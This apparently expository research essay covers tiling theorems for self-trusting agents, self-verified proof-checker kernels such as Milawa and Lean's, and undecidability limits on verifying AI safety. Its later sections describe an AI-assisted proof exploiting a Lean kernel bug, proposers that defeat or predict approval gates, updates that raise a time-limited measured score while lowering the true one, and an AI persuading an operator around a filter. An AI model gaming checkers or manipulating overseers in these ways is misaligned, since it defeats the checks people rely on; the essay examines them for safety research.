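Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity to modify the other agent, it does not prefer to do so. An agent's properties tile if its earlier versions trust its later ones in this sense.

Ordinary decision theories fail this test in some situations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying on heads gains $45 on average. An ordinary agent with access to its own code would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

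*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason to change. A UDT agent pays the $10 because it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. It picks the one with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs. Demski and colleagues add a *fairness assumption*, that a policy's utility depends only on outward behaviour. An environment that penalized agents for being written in C++ would violate this assumption.

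With this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday so that it will press a green button on Tuesday. It could instead pretend to rewire itself on Monday and press the button on Tuesday anyway. The two policies look the same from outside, so by fairness they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that doesn't self-modify.

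Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one computation settles every choice at the start, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. UDT 1.0 is more realistic because the agent chooses each action separately when needed, without knowing exactly what it will choose elsewhere.

Making each choice separately can go wrong. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If its original beliefs give an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5, while a UDT 1.1 agent, which plans both choices together, would press green both times and get $10.

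A *coordination assumption* rules out such traps. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. If the agent strictly prefers to modify itself in some situation, fairness implies that the policy that only pretends to do so is equally good overall. Coordination then implies that pretending looks at least as good as self-modification in that situation, which contradicts the strict preference. UDT 1.0 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

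The weakness is that trust comes almost directly from the coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues themselves call it "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

Their third theorem covers an agent that reasons about its own decision procedure. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not which action this will produce. The theorem assumes that a self-modification changes only one other choice and doesn't cause further self-modification. The main new assumption, *faith in joint argmax*, requires the agent to expect its future choice to be at least as good as the best option it can now identify. For example, if the agent rates one later option at 5 and another at 7, it must rate "whatever I choose later" at 7 or more, so it has no reason to fix the choice now.

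Demski and colleagues admit this is still a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption is also a poor fit when an agent has reason to doubt its later judgement, which is when self-trust is most in question.

Logical induction would be a natural way to model an agent that is uncertain about its own computations, but it does not combine easily with UDT. A UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had learned from later calculations whenever that helps, but they do not yet know how to define one. *Coherent Care*, a later essay in defence of UDT, also counts the need to supply those initial beliefs as a real drawback.

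### Later work on the assumptions

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the idea that self-modifying actions are a special class whose effects are certain. The agent now estimates that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from early 2026, Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which had appeared by June 2026, tries to remove the assumption that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The paper has no byline, but it is on the website of a mathematics PhD student identified there only as Ed. The site lists a paper showing that repeated "cyclic ablation" fails to remove deception from a language model. Kapelko (2025) reports that result in *Cyclic Ablation*, so Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko.

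The paper supposes that the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε. Following the 2025 proof step by step, it shows that the agent can then prefer a self-modification by at most ε, because none of the later steps magnifies the error. It also considers an agent that learns by testing whether strategies earn their promised rewards. Under further conditions, this agent's average error approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

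An average can hide rare mistakes. If the agent made a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. The error rate would tend to zero, but the errors would never stop, and a single bad rewrite might be irreversible.

One set of conditions requires certain choices to be independent of each other. Another instead requires the agent to commit to exploring, trying every relevant pair of choices infinitely often but less and less frequently. Exploration becomes rare enough that it does not affect the average. The agent can also explore without rewriting itself, because fairness lets it test the equivalent outward behaviour instead.

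The paper leaves open what happens if the successor has its own logical inductor. The argument would then need rewriting to handle two sets of prices. The paper's results therefore apply to an agent that changes one of its own future choices, but not yet to one that builds a new reasoner.

### What estimates can and cannot replace

Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach, explaining in a forum discussion that probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look much less suspicious. Demski also thinks it better to prove safety properties of a whole system, under stated assumptions, than to demand a proof for every action. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a training programme's description of Demski's research, adds that absolute safety cannot be proved without assumptions.

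Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, perhaps through Payor's lemma, which states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses only the checking and joining conditions, and not formalised checking, the step where Löb's proof fails for probabilities.

I think Demski is right that an agent should not have to prove every action safe. But the tiling theorems replace that proof with a much weaker conclusion about preferences. Suppose an agent's utility function rewards it for opening a valve that should stay closed. The theorems apply to this agent as well as to a safe one, and if their assumptions hold, it will not strictly prefer to change itself into an agent that leaves the valve alone. The theorems can therefore help preserve a good goal, but they cannot show that the goal is good. They also allow the agent to be indifferent,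 so it might still remove a safeguard if it expected this not to affect its utility.

Small risks can also add up over many successors. A designer could limit the total by allowing a 0.5% chance of failure at the first handover, 0.25% at the second, 0.125% at the third and so on, which keeps the total at or below 1% even if the chain never ends. But this works only if the agent can already distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% one. Logical induction guarantees accuracy only in the limit, so the designer can't use it to determine when the first handover would be safe.

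## 2006 to 2026: proof checkers that verify proof checkers

Software developers approve a simpler kind of successor whenever they replace a proof checker that people rely on with a new version. Systems such as HOL Light, Coq and Lean limit the risk by having a small program, called the *kernel*, check every step of a proof. Mistakes elsewhere in the system should then be unable to make it accept a false statement as a theorem, but a mistake in the kernel still can. Several groups have therefore tried to prove kernels correct, sometimes in the same system that the kernel serves.

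### Kernels verified in their own systems

HOL Light is a proof checker for higher-order logic, which can make claims about all sets and functions as well as all numbers. Its kernel has about 400 lines of code. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) described the kernel's rules inside HOL Light and set out to prove that they lead only to true statements. By the second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light cannot prove this about its whole logic unless that logic is inconsistent, so Harrison proved two theorems that are close to this result.

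The first theorem is about a weaker logic, HOL without the axiom that an infinite collection exists. A model of this logic needs only finite collections, and full HOL has a collection large enough to contain them all, so it can prove the weaker logic consistent. The second theorem is about full HOL, but Harrison proved it in HOL plus an axiom that provides a collection large enough to contain a model of HOL. A faulty rule of inference would probably have blocked both proofs, unless the fault involved only infinite collections.

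Harrison's proofs assume that the description matches the real code, and they omit the rules for introducing definitions. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later covered definitions and proved that a working kernel follows the rules of the logic.

In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a checker for Coq, now called Rocq, that they had written and verified in Coq. They proved that the checker accepts only what Coq's rules allow, assuming *strong normalisation*, the property that simplifying a valid expression always ends. A proof in Coq is itself an expression, and no fully simplified expression proves a contradiction, so strong normalisation implies that Coq is consistent. This is why Coq cannot prove strong normalisation. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro mentions a further assumption about the part of Coq that rejects endless recursive definitions. That part has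 been a source of soundness bugs.

Lean4Lean is a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes about a third longer than the official kernel. Strong normalisation is false for Lean, meaning that simplifying a term may never end, so Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls. This is safe because Lean4Lean accepts a proof only after completing the check.

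When the paper appeared in 2026, Carneiro had proved that the main checking functions obey a formal statement of Lean's rules, but the proof did not yet cover adding new definitions or *inductive types*. These are types defined by how their members are built, as the natural numbers are built from 0 and "add one". The proof also relied on some properties of the rules that Carneiro had once published as theorems. The paper lists them as conjectures because one of the lemmas behind them turned out to be wrong. Even a finished proof would need an outside assumption, and Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean is consistent assumes that set theory remains consistent when we add axioms about very large sets.

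The unfinished work had already exposed a bug. Lean stores a short number with each expression to record whether it contains variables that still need values. This number could overflow in a very deeply nested expression, and Lean would then print an error message and carry on with the value 0, which means "no variables". Someone could use an expression nested about 17 million levels deep to derive a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug without running anything, by working out why he couldn't prove that the stored number was always right.

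A complete proof for a different kernel followed in October 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that this set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof. Con-leche is still fast, checking Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

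### How Milawa replaces its own checker

In all of these projects, people decide which kernel to run. Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, can replace its own checker while running, once it has accepted a proof that the replacement is faithful. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains how.

Milawa starts with a Level 1 checker, about 800 lines long, that accepts only proofs written out in the most basic steps. Even deriving "B or A" from "A or B" takes more than one step. The proof starts with the line "not A or A", then applies a rule that derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", with A in place of C. A checker that allowed the whole derivation as one step would accept much shorter proofs.

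A user can ask Milawa to switch to such a checker, N, after proving its *fidelity claim*:

For every x, if N accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is a p that the Level 1 checker accepts as a proof of φ.

Davis and Myreen wrote a program that expands the new one-step move in the example into basic steps. They then proved in Milawa that the expansion is always a valid proof with the right conclusion. With a program like this for each new kind of step, we can expand a whole proof from the first line to the last.

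Level 2 adds 26 such moves. Proving its fidelity claim took 4,188 theorems, most of them about basic utilities, and the proofs took up 1.7 gigabytes. Level 2 then checked the shorter proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, which can carry out an entire strategy for finding a proof as one step. Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one moderately difficult theorem. They could not construct a Level 1 proof because the attempt used more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking the Level 2 proof took nearly nine hours, while the Level 11 proof took under three minutes.

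### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

Let □φ mean that the Level 1 checker accepts some proof of φ, and let □ₙφ mean the same for the new checker N. The fidelity claim is then □ₙφ → □φ for every φ, which goes from one kind of provability to another. The parent agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model needed □φ → φ, which goes from provability to truth. Löb's theorem restricts only claims of this second form.

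If N is an exact copy of the Level 1 checker, for instance, its fidelity claim is the trivial □φ → □φ. Milawa can therefore approve a checker as strong as its own, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent could not do. It needs no reflection principle because it only has to prove that the new checker's theorems are already provable at Level 1, not that they are true.

Milawa still moves from "N accepted a proof of φ" to φ itself, but in its program rather than in its logic. After the switch, the program adds φ to its list of theorems whenever N accepts a proof of φ. This is harmless if the fidelity claim is true. But Milawa has only proved the claim, so we need some outside reason to think that what Milawa proves is true.

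Consistency would not be a good enough reason. The consistent theory T′ wrongly asserts its own inconsistency, so it proves that every sentence has a proof in T′. It therefore proves the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. A version of Milawa based on T′ would install this checker and then accept 0 = 1, which T′ does not prove.

A stricter rule would avoid this, for example by requiring the user to name the program that expands N's proofs and give a limit on its running time that can be calculated in advance. The claim would then be that every proof N accepts passes a definite check. This is a universal safety sentence, and a consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic proves no false sentences of that kind. Davis and Myreen's proofs already use expanding programs, although Milawa's switch command does not require them.

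Davis and Myreen supplied the outside reason by using another prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic proves only true statements, that the kernel's code follows this logic, and that the system running the code executes it correctly, down to its 8,200 lines of machine code. So Milawa will never accept a false statement, however many times it switches proof checkers. The guarantee still depends on HOL4, a description of the processor, the hardware, and a small unverified program that allocates memory. Gödel's theorem does not rule out this proof, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's.

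The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the computer runs compiled code. If the two differed, even a perfect proof would not apply to the checker that runs. Milawa therefore creates the function and the code from the same definition.

### A reflection principle in working software

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took the more ambitious approach in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). Their software, built in HOL4, produces theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". This is consistent with Löb's theorem because "provable" means provable in ordinary HOL, while the theorems themselves also assume that a certain very large set exists.

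The large set makes it possible to build a model of HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in the model, but in the model, sentences are about the model's own objects. For example, "seven is prime" is about the objects that represent numbers there. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore had to show that φ means the same inside the model and outside it.

They also implemented *model polymorphism*, a relative of the parameter κ designed for systems that replace themselves, by assuming an endless series of larger and larger sets. An agent with these tools could conclude that a successor's actions are safe, which it could not conclude from a fidelity claim alone. But its designers must accept much stronger axioms than Milawa needs.

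### What has actually gone wrong

In a talk on the HOL Light work, Harrison described one attitude to bugs in theorem provers, the "robust view", which holds that bugs do happen but are unlikely to yield an apparent proof of a real result. That is reasonable if the person writing the proof is honest, since the checker would accept an honest mistake only if it happened to trigger a rare bug. It is less reassuring when a capable AI system is searching for anything the checker will accept.

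On 25 July 2026, Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd numbers and adding 1 always leads to 1. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled inductive types. When processing certain definitions, the kernel discarded an expression without checking it, so an invalid expression could go undetected and lead to a contradiction.

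Nanoda, an independent Lean checker, checked the expression that the official kernel had skipped. But the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which the hidden expression was built to exploit. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug only a week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had copied that part of the design and not yet verified it.

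Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a security-focused AI at OpenAI had since helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them, which weakens Paulson's argument. However, those bugs came from a deliberate search. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda also accepted a false proof based on another kernel bug, which Lean's developers then fixed.

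Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) presented a tiny file that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The file exploited a fault in a function that extracts part of a string.

A formal proof can also be correct without matching the argument people think it confirms. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. The mismatch doesn't make the Lean theorem false, but it means that checking the Lean proof does not check the written argument.

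These problems matter more now that AI systems produce mathematics in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. It also warns that readers should test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that for many of these papers nobody has yet done so systematically.

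These repeated failures came from bugs in the code, not from incompleteness. An incomplete theory leaves some true statements without proofs, so a sound checker for it may block a safe action, whereas a bug can make the checker approve a dangerous one. Gödel's theorem explains why each verification project needs an assumption from outside the system it verifies, such as strong normalisation or the existence of large sets. Those assumptions have held up so far.

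Verified kernels such as con-leche address the failures in the code. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same method. Lean users can now run the official kernel and four others on the same proof.

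### What a self-modifying agent could copy

The simplest design based on this work keeps one small checker fixed and lets the agent rewrite everything else, including its planner and its method of finding proofs. Milawa similarly lets its user interface skip proofs or add false axioms, because the kernel checks the finished proof separately.

A more flexible design also lets the agent replace the checker, provided that it first proves the fidelity claim. If the original theory is sound, every action the agent approves has a proof in that theory, however many times it replaces the checker. The theories do not get weaker with each replacement, unlike in designs where each agent trusts only a weaker successor. This is essentially Wei Dai's suggestion for the Gödel machine, that a new proof searcher need only prove the same theorems as the old one.

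It also carries the same risk that a faster search may reach a harmful action sooner. The replacements preserve whatever guarantee the first checker gave, along with its mistakes.

However, the theory never gets stronger. An agent that begins with Peano arithmetic can adopt faster and faster checkers, but none of them will accept a proof that the program based on Goodstein sequences shuts down on every input. The agent may still gain a great deal in practice, because many statements provable in the original theory have no proof short enough to write out in basic steps. To go beyond that theory, the agent would need an axiom that proves something new, and a fidelity claim cannot justify such an axiom.

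The checker also has to be secure against the agent whose proofs it checks. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describes a bug that could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. An agent that can rewrite its own memory has similar access unless its designers run the checker somewhere the agent cannot reach. Even an agent that is not hostile may end up exploiting a bug if it keeps whatever methods get its proposals approved and finding a bug is easier than finding a proof.

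## 2017 to 2026: theorems that AI safety cannot be verified in general

Since 2017, researchers have argued that no tool can correctly report, for every AI system, whether it is safe, and some conclude that nobody can verify a general AI system at all. Milawa does not need such a tool, because it installs a new proof checker only after someone has proved a claim about that particular checker.

Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" for this limit in 2017. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reports that he used it broadly and informally, to mean that no one can fully verify proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. He also raised the problem of who verifies the verifier. Later papers replaced the informal argument with theorems about what programs can compute, and most of these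 papers start from Rice's theorem.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given *semantic* property, unless every program has the property or none does. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input and on which inputs make it run forever. For example, "outputs 5 on input 3" is semantic, but "has at most 100 lines" is not, and a program can check the latter by counting lines.

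No program can decide, for every program, whether it is safe in the sense of never outputting a certain forbidden string. Given any machine M and input w, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w without showing the results, and outputs the forbidden string if that run ends. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. A program that could decide safety could therefore also be used to decide whether any given machine halts on a given input, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

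The same argument works for each of the other properties. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. We choose a program for which the opposite is true, and write a new program that first runs M on w and then behaves like the chosen one. Deciding whether the new program has the property tells us whether M halts on w.

Rice's theorem does not distinguish between confirming that a program is safe and confirming that it is unsafe, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines the two separately. When safety means never taking a prohibited action, we can confirm every violation by running the program until the violation occurs. However, no method that relies on checkable evidence can confirm every safe program without also confirming some unsafe ones.

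Some other requirements are harder to check, because no such method can confirm every compliant program or every violator. One is that a program must answer every customer eventually. A customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and even after a thousand customers have been answered, the next may wait forever. Another is that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives.

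### A gate for self-improvement

A self-improving system seems to have an easier task because it only has to judge the updates it proposes. Brian Moser and colleagues study this case in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026). They consider a *gate*, a program that takes the current agent p and a proposed update q, always halts, and either approves or rejects q. In practice, the gate might be a set of tests or an automated reviewer.

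They score an agent 1 if it outputs 1 when run on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The gate should approve every update that raises the score and reject all others.

No gate can do this. Let p be an agent that outputs 0. A program can contain a description of its own code, much as a sentence of arithmetic can refer to its own code number, so we can write an update q that works as follows:

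1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate approves q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate approves q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is better than p. The gate is therefore wrong in both cases. The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some agent scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, because whether q improves on a fixed p is a semantic property of q. But their proof also constructs an update that defeats the gate, and they compare this to systems that learn to exploit their evaluators.

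Their next theorem goes beyond Rice's. Suppose a search program only has to find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, and it can read the code of the program that generates the list. We can write a generator whose first proposal is an update q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. The update q runs the search program on the generator, then outputs 0 if the search returns q and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q is no better than p. If the search returns a copy of p or nothing, it has missed q, the only improvement on the list.

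Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and, for each update, gives the right verdict with probability at least two thirds. If it halts however the coins land, it can use only finitely many sequences of tosses on a given update. An ordinary program could try them all and choose the more probable verdict, which would make it a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct an update that defeats it, but one still exists, and a proposer could learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

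A gate can easily avoid one kind of mistake if we tolerate the other. For example, a gate that rejects everything never approves a bad update. A gate that requires proof, as in the Gödel machine, is more useful, but it must still miss infinitely many improvements, because a program can list all the updates that have proofs but no program can list all the real improvements.

### A test with a time limit

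The paper's third main theorem is positive. It assumes that an agent's *measured* score is 1 only if the agent outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, T, and that both the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are limited. A search program can then run every proposal and will always find one that raises the measured score, if one exists. The earlier trick fails because the search takes more than T steps, so an update that runs the search would time out and score 0. Moser and colleagues have formalised all three theorems in the proof checker Lean.

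The guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true one, which counts correct answers however long they take. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on all of them. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and wrong on another:

| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
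|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of these updates refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which select agents by benchmark scores, could drift in the same way if their tests have time limits. In this example, occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the proposer anticipates the retests.

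### Restricting AI systems to programs that halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose requiring a model to always reach a final state in finitely many steps. They published a version of this argument in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

No algorithm can decide whether a program is safe on every input, even among programs known to always halt. For any machine M, we can write a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps, then outputs the forbidden string if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it is safe on every input exactly when M never halts. Deciding whether such programs are safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

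If there are also only finitely many inputs, we can run the program on each one. Pérez-Acle describes the systems that Melo and colleagues study as taking inputs of fixed length, which makes the number of inputs finite. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 bits, far more than any computer could test.

Checking a program by reading its code is not always quicker than running it. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about whether a program will do something forbidden within T steps must take time roughly proportional to T on some short programs. Such a program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps is wrong. In a test of eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, only the one that simulated the program for the full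 T steps gave correct answers.

Gumbau Mezquita replies differently to Melo and colleagues. We can in principle check any one finite system exhaustively, but an AI that modifies itself needs a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might adopt. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. There is therefore no general method for finding such guarantees.

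Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving particular statements about all finite structures. For example, a short proof by induction shows that every finite, non-empty queue has a last member, whatever its length. The designers of a self-modifying system need a proof about the configurations their own system can adopt, and the theorem does not show that they will fail to find one.

### Safety after self-modification

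Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself, with self-modification modelled as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. The new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these and some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

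Gumbau Mezquita draws two stronger conclusions that the theorem does not support. The first is that no algorithm can tell us whether a program's next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. The second is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

In the paper's example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the rule produces a new version that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. The new version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the present program is safe, we can correctly answer that the next version will not be. The only undecidable question in this example is whether the present program is safe.

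For some other rules, the first conclusion is correct. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs "ok" on input 0. Let its next version run the old program on input 1 and output "ok" if that run ends. A safe old program may or may not halt on input 1, so no algorithm can decide in general whether the new version is safe.

Designers can avoid such rules, though. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem need not apply if a system may make only certain modifications, but expects this to reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. Milawa imposes such a restriction by requiring a fidelity proof, and it still allows any number of new checkers.

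Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI system can adequately supervise another only if it is as general as the system it supervises, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. This assumes that a simpler verifier can only observe how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs. For any such set, there is a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. But a verifier can also read code, and a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs. HOL Light's small kernel, for instance, can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself.

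### The appeal to Gödel

Gumbau Mezquita also argues from incompleteness, saying that first-order logic is too weak for reasoning about a general AI because it cannot rule out non-standard models and "does not contain PA". On this argument, a verifier must use a framework that does contain PA, and Gödel's theorem makes that framework incomplete.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a first-order theory. If "first-order logic" means logic without any axioms, it does not prove the axioms of PA, but we can add them without leaving first-order logic. Non-standard models show that PA leaves some questions open, but its proofs are still reliable because whatever PA proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

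We can repair the argument using only Robinson arithmetic, which is weaker than PA. Robinson arithmetic is essentially undecidable, so every consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that contains it is incomplete. For each such theory, Rosser's sentence gives a safe program that the theory cannot prove safe. But the theory may still prove that the program someone wants to run is safe.

### A limit based on information content

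*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) derives a limit on verification from the amount of information in an AI system's behaviour. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million repetitions of "01".

In Hasan's model, a text x records an input, the AI's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that if T is a sound theory whose theorems a program can list, then for every large enough n, T cannot prove "P(x) is true and x has complexity greater than n" for any particular x.

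The proof follows an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose T proved such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could search the proofs of T until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the x in that statement. The program needs some fixed code, say 10,000 binary digits, and about 20 more to specify n. So a program of about 10,020 digits would print x, which contradicts the statement that printing x takes more than a million.

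Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This does not follow, because certifying a case x requires proving that x complies with the policy, P(x), not that x is complex. For example, a policy might require a car to stay at least two metres from every object in its record. A program can check any record by comparing numbers, and Robinson arithmetic can prove every correct result, however complex the record is.

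Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That is a sensible design, but a fixed program that checks these proofs is also a fixed verifier. If Hasan's conclusion were right, it would limit this design too.

Pérez-Acle does prove a limit on size. Suppose a checker approves programs by checking certificates of their safety, and approves only safe ones. We can write a program that searches for a certificate the checker would accept for it, and does something forbidden if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and become unsafe. The search therefore never ends, so the program is safe but the checker never approves it. The program is as long as the checker plus a roughly constant amount of extra code, which was about 940 characters for four checkers of between 64 and 409 characters.

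### From every program to one program

These theorems show that no procedure can judge every program correctly. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and cites Rice's and Gödel's theorems, among others, as showing that absolute control of general-purpose AI is impossible. It adds that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. A simple design shows why such conclusions do not follow from Rice's theorem.

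Let U be a universal program, which can run any other program on any input. U can send messages only through a filter, which deletes any finished message that matches the forbidden string "OPEN VALVE" and sends all others.

The combined program never sends the forbidden string, because the only instruction that sends anything is in the filter, and it runs only after the comparison finds a difference. PA can prove this by induction on the steps of the run. The proof covers every input and every program that U might run, including programs that search for contradictions in PA.

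The combined program is still universal. If U writes its results in digits, the filter never blocks them, so the program can compute everything U could alone. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever sends "OPEN VALVE", but we have proved the answer for this program, which is the only one we wanted to know about.

The proof also remains valid however often we replace U with another program, provided that no replacement can change the filter or send messages some other way. The filter stays small even if U becomes very complex, because it only has to compare each message with ten characters.

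Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remarked in 2013 that a designer may choose programs it can understand. Melo and colleagues suggest doing this by building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction, but only if combining the operations preserves alignment. For example, reading a private file and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file.

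According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper in such cases needs only a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and no program it must refuse. The list may leave out other safe programs. One working example is the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a similar view of the theorems, despite its title. According to the paper, worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but they do limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions.

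The hard cases seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and tested whether they did anything forbidden. Running each one for 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. This result is less reassuring if a capable AI writes the programs and knows how the gate works, because it could construct hard cases deliberately.

### What a filter leaves out

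The filter is easy to verify because its requirement is about a single string. But the AI behind it could write to a human operator and persuade them to open the valve by hand, and the proof would still be correct. To rule this out by proof, the designers would need a formal description of which messages lead people to do harmful things, and nobody has one. Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as manipulation, are of this kind.

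Requirements are hard to formalise even when people can state them in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents based on language models, calls specification a bottleneck. Automatic translations into formal language usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. Verification can then give false assurance, because it proves something other than what the user wanted.

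Insisting on proof can also make a system less useful. The survey cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Pérez-Acle measured what share of safe systems a very crude rule admits. The rule admits a system only if it contains no forbidden action anywhere, even in a part that never runs. Among all possible systems with three states, it admitted 71.9% of the safe ones, but with five states it admitted only 47.3%. A better rule would admit more safe systems but take more work to design and apply.

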